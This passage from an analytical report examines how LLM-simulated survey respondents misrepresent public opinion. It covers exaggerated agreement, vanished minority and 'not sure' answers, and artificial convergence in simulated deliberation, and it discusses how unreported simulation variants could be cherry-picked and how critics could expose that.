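Testing many versions of a question can take little time and money. In timings from Shor and colleagues, a mid-sized open model on a home graphics card took about 12 hours to answer 30 questions as 1,000 people, or about 24 minutes a question. At that rate, twenty versions of the company's question would take eight hours, so the team could run them overnight and choose one in the morning. The largest models cost more. Pew Research Center had to cut its January sample from 8,512 people to 6,700 because of the price of running Opus 4.6. But Pew's twins had very long personas and answered an entire questionnaire, so a designer with one question and short personas would spend far less.

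Unreported simulations are also easier to hide than unreported human surveys. If a company commissions twenty human surveys, there are invoices, and the panel company or any of the thousands of respondents could reveal that the surveys took place. If it runs twenty simulations on its own computers, nobody else is involved, and it can remove the evidence of 19 of them by deleting their files. If the company keeps the files, however, they are a better record than any pollster has, since they can contain every prompt, setting and answer.

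Simulation has an even greater advantage over human polling when outsiders want to replicate a result, provided that the designer publishes the method. A critic who doubts a human poll has to pay for another one, and opinion may have changed by then. Cummins could test 66 alternatives to Argyle's configuration because Argyle's team had described its procedure in detail, and Cummins has posted the data and code for others to check.

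Critics could do the same to the company. They wouldn't know how many variants it had tried, but they could run 100 of their own and see where the published figure fell among them. If their results averaged 48% with a standard deviation of 6 points, only about one variant in 30 would reach 59%. The company might have been lucky, but it would have to explain why it chose that variant. If it published only the percentage and the number of personas, roughly as Heartland Forward did with its maternal health figures, critics could still build a simulation and get 48%, but the company could reply that they had run a different simulation.

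## How simulated samples exaggerate agreement

A company that reports 59% support for its rule still has to answer to the other 41%. If it reported 98%, opponents would look like a fringe, and hardly anyone would question its claim that the public had agreed. In this dispute, a method that makes a divided public look united is therefore worse than its average error suggests. The average treats an error that turns 64% into 76% the same as one that turns 86% into 98%, although the second removes most of the dissenters from the result.

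### Near-unanimity among Pew's digital twins

Pew's main study used Claude Opus 4.6 to replicate three surveys, from January, March and April 2026, though Pew used two models for the January survey. The March and April samples contained 3,398 and 4,981 digital twins, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026). Smith reports that the twins' results were off by 12 points on average across nearly 300 questions, and by more than 15 points on about 28% of them. On some questions, nearly all the twins gave the same answer.

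| Share who say... | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| China benefits more than the US from their trade | 42% | 98% |
| China has been getting stronger | 62% | 100% |
| Iran's influence has stayed the same | 33% | 92% |
| India has been getting stronger | 30% | 88% |
| they have trouble falling asleep "some days" | 36% | 77% |

On trade, 24% of real respondents said both countries benefit equally, 19% weren't sure and 10% thought the United States benefits more. Almost none of the simulated respondents gave these answers. The simulation still got the most popular answer right, so a designer who checked only that would have missed the lost disagreement.

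Pew Research Center also found that on 47% of the questions, at least one option got no responses from the twins, which never happened with the human respondents. On 77% of the questions, at least one option got responses from fewer than 5% of the twins, compared with 27% of the questions for the human respondents.

Twins can also bunch in the middle of a scale, which hides strong opposition. When asked how well "keeps his promises" describes Donald Trump, 40% of people said "not at all well", but only 3% of the twins did. Many twins chose a milder answer, and 53% of them said it described Trump very or fairly well, compared with 38% of people. If the same thing happened with the company's rule, the company would see mild reservations when it should have expected a campaign against the rule.

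Twins were also undecided less often than people. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic respondents express certainty and factual knowledge* (2026) found that on opinion questions with a "not sure" option, people chose it 16% of the time and twins 4%, even though Pew had told the twins that it was realistic not to know about some topics. The twins were also too well informed: 98% answered correctly that the First Amendment guarantees freedom of the press, compared with 52% of people. Simulated respondents might therefore show a much better understanding of the company's rule than real people would, and approve or disapprove of it for reasons that few people have thought of.

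Bourdieu showed that pollsters can also manufacture agreement by leaving out people who gave no answer. But those people are still in the pollster's data, and a critic can ask for them to be counted. If simulated personas never answer "not sure", the data contains no sign that anyone was undecided.

### Two united camps

On the war with Iran that began in February 2026, Pew Research Center found much more agreement within each party among the twins than among people. The twins as a whole were divided over the American strikes, with 48% approving, compared with 36% of people. But among Republicans and people who lean Republican, 93% of the twins approved, compared with 67% of people. Among Democrats and those who lean Democratic, 94% of the twins thought the conflict would leave the Iranian people worse off, compared with 56% of people.

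So simulation can exaggerate both agreement within groups and division between them, which matters for methods that look for common ground. CIP and Anthropic scored each statement in their consultation by multiplying the shares of two opinion groups that agreed with it, and the cutoff was 0.723. Suppose 67% of one group and 65% of the other agree with a statement. Its score is 0.44, well below the cutoff. If a simulation raises both shares to 93%, the score becomes 0.86 and the statement enters the constitution as something on which both groups agree. If one group favours a statement and the other narrowly opposes it, simulation might instead lower the score by exaggerating the second group's opposition.

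The errors are also larger for some groups than for others. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports average errors of 16.1 points for Republicans and 15.1 for Black adults. The twins also poorly represented people without a college education and people who seldom use the internet. *When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada and found lower accuracy for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. Giving every group the survey's average answer was more accurate than using the models' answers for particular groups.

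Ratto reports that models exaggerated the differences between groups on some topics but understated them on others, and that different models sometimes distorted the same group in different ways on the same question. A designer therefore can't correct the results by shrinking every gap between groups by a fixed amount.

### Why minority answers disappear

Simulated samples probably exaggerate agreement in part because a model gives each persona the most common answer among people who fit its description. A description rarely determines what a person thinks. If 55 of every 100 people with the same background support a rule, 55 of every 100 such personas should say yes, but all 100 will if each gives the most common answer.

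Suppose the public consists of three equal-sized groups, with 60%, 55% and 52% supporting the company's rule. Real support is about 56%. If a model estimated all three percentages exactly but always gave each group's more likely answer, simulated support would be 100%.

This tendency could also help explain why a change in wording sometimes affects simulated results too much and sometimes not at all. If a new wording lowers support in the third group from 52% to 48%, real support falls by about one point, but simulated support drops from 100% to 67%. If the wording instead lowers support in the first group from 60% to 52%, real support falls by nearly three points, but simulated support doesn't change.

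Drawing each answer at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities, corrects the exaggerated agreement only if those probabilities are realistic. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had 640 Korean personas choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, using OpenAI's GPT-6-sol as the main model. The simulated results for demographic groups differed from human surveys by an average of 29 points with randomness off and 31 points with it on.

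At least 79% of the personas took the same side on seven of the eight questions. In the human surveys, no side got more than 70% on any question. For example, all the personas preferred more flexible work for parents to higher parental-leave benefits, compared with 61% of the people surveyed.

The human respondents had chosen from longer lists of options, so Jang and colleagues also gave the personas the original questionnaire. This didn't close the gap. On it, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region picked the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for two people matched in the same way. Adding a full life story to four demographic facts didn't help either, leaving the average error on the eight questions at about 30 points.

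Training may be the reason the probabilities are unrealistic. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on questions from 20 datasets, on topics such as moral dilemmas, economic choices and political opinions. Its score compares a model's predicted distribution of answers with the real one. A perfect prediction scores 100, and dividing people equally among the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

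Hu and colleagues then compared 13 models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. They sorted the questions by *entropy*, a measure of how evenly people's answers are spread. It runs from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when every option is equally popular. Where people mostly agreed, the training raised the score by up to 40 points. The benefit disappeared at an entropy of about 0.8, which for a yes/no question is a split of about 76 to 24. On the most divided questions, the trained versions did worse than the originals. The company's 56–44 split has an entropy of 0.99, well within the range where the training lowered the score.

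Hu and colleagues explain this by what each stage of training penalises. A model's basic training on text minimises

D(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q)

where p is how often each continuation occurs in human writing and q is the probability the model gives it. If people say yes and no equally often and the model always says yes, the penalty is infinite, because the model has ruled out something that people do say. Methods such as RLHF minimise the same quantity with the roles reversed, D(q‖σ), where σ favours answers that earn a high reward. If yes and no earn equal rewards, a model that always says yes pays a penalty of only log 2, or about 0.7. It loses little by leaving out an acceptable answer.

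Using models without assistant training wouldn't solve the problem. The best of these models scored only 15.9, because assistant training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and Hu and colleagues estimate that this helped more than the loss of variety hurt. The comparison is also slightly uneven, because the team read these models' answers from their internal probabilities but asked the assistant-trained ones to state percentages. The score also magnifies errors on questions that divide people, where an equal split is already a good guess.

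Models may also produce too many answers that sound respectable. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* found that simulated answers to sensitive questions in an American election survey clustered on socially acceptable options. Neutral, third-person wording made the answers more varied and closer to people's, while instructions to be sincere did not consistently help. The apparent level of agreement therefore depended partly on the designer's wording. A simulated sample might well answer yes almost unanimously to "Should an assistant help to prevent serious harm?" because yes is obviously the respectable answer.

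### Deliberation that converges by itself

A designer might hope to bring back some realistic disagreement by letting personas argue with each other. Agreement after a debate would also sound more impressive than agreement in a poll, because it suggests people listened to the other side and changed their minds.

Jang and colleagues put personas into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of discussion. After each round, they privately asked every persona which position it held. Between 35% and 50% changed sides. On six of the seven questions that had enough personas on both sides, an even split became a clear majority. Two other models rated the exchanges as respectful and increasingly responsive to what others had written.

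The team then ran the same personas as "sealed monologues", in which each one saw only its own earlier contributions. In five of the six models tested, the groups ended in nearly the same place as before. On most questions, groups also finished at similar levels of support whether they had started evenly split or all on one side. The model was mostly drifting towards a position it would have reached without the other personas' arguments, although the transcripts alone would look like people persuading each other.

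One line in the prompt could prevent much of this drift. When Jang and colleagues restated each persona's starting position before it spoke, far fewer personas changed sides. A designer could therefore make a simulated public converge through discussion or keep its original views, without changing any of the arguments.

Jang and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing simulated respondents with a real deliberative poll. In 2017, a panel of South Korean citizens studied and discussed whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. Among those who took a side, support for resuming was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after the panel had studied the issue and 59.2% after the final three-day session. The researchers built 498 personas for each model from real respondents' records and had them debate the same question. All six models ended with a majority for stopping construction. When the researchers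 gave each persona its respondent's real first answer and restated it, five of the six ended with a majority for resuming, mostly because the personas took the side they were told to take.

The simulated sessions were much simpler than the real ones, which included expert presentations and moderators, and each persona was based on only five facts about a respondent, plus any stated opinion. All six models gave the panel's recommendations correctly when asked directly, so the problem wasn't missing information about the outcome. Novelli and colleagues suggested using simulation to check whether several rounds of discussion reduce polarisation. This result is a warning against that use, because personas whose opinions converge on their own would make almost any number of rounds look successful. The safeguard they proposed, which is to reproduce a past event first, would have caught the problem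 here.

Jang and colleagues see more promise in using such debates to collect arguments. Over the three rounds, the personas nearly doubled the number of distinct reasons they gave, and most gave reasons for both sides. Nobody has compared those reasons with the ones real citizens give. A company could still read them for objections to its rule, without treating the number of personas who raised each objection as evidence.

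### Where simulation comes close

Simulations don't always produce a false consensus. In Pew's January survey, 63% of people said their side had been losing more often than winning in politics. The figure was also 63% in Opus's simulation but 100% in GPT-5.1's, according to Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026). The twins estimated Democrats' approval of Trump to within three points in both January and April. Enns accepts that simulation can approximate results for the most commonly asked poll questions.

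An average error of 12 points may also not be the best these models can do. Pew had each twin answer separately to see where simulations fail and how they represent different groups, but it notes in its methodology that asking a model directly for the overall percentages is generally more accurate. A company that needed only an overall figure could therefore do better by dropping the personas and asking for that estimate directly. It could then no longer present the result as the views of 1,000 simulated citizens, so its claim might be less persuasive but would be more honest.

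Better models should help too. Pew says that newer models and better methods could produce smaller errors, and Hu and colleagues found that scores rose steadily with model size, although extra reasoning time brought no meaningful gain. But the six recent models that Jang and colleagues tested, including GPT-6-sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, were still 23 to 31 points from the human surveys on average. None of them correctly predicted which of two groups would be more favourable in even half of 110 comparisons. Some were small, cheap models, and all ran without extended reasoning, so stronger ones might do better.

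### Opinion about AI

Pew came closest to testing opinion about AI with its questions on data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI systems run on. In the January survey, 49% of people had heard "a little" about them, 25% "a lot" and 26% "nothing at all". Among the twins, 94% had heard a little, 3% a lot and 3% nothing at all. A simulation that is this inaccurate about who has heard of a subject is a poor guide to who has an opinion on it. But data centers raise issues of land, jobs and electricity, so these errors don't show how well twins would predict views on an assistant's values.

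Pew first asked about data centers in January, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026). Pew's wider results don't support blaming the twins' mistakes on the lack of earlier polls. The three surveys included more than 120 questions that Pew had asked before, and the average error on those was also 12 points. However, Enns found that simulation failed on most novel questions, so the evidence is divided on whether a long polling record makes a model more accurate.

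Past polls also help expose mistakes in simulations. If 46% of simulated Americans approve of Trump, anyone can compare that figure with years of human polls. But if 95% of simulated respondents want assistants to withhold dangerous information, there may be no human figure to compare it with, and a company that finds the result sensible has no particular reason to doubt it.

Opinions on new subjects can also change quickly. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who consider data centers mostly bad for the environment rose from 39% in January to 54% in August, while the share who consider them mostly bad for the quality of life nearby rose from 30% to 49%. A model trained before such a change can miss it. Trump's approval among people fell from 37% to 34% between January and April, but approval among their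 simulated twins was 46% both times.

When Pew asked Americans in August about five effects of data centers, between 18% and 32% said they weren't sure about each one, even after months of protests and political argument. The share with no view on the company's rule may well be larger, and a silicon sample is likely to count most of those people as supporters or opponents.
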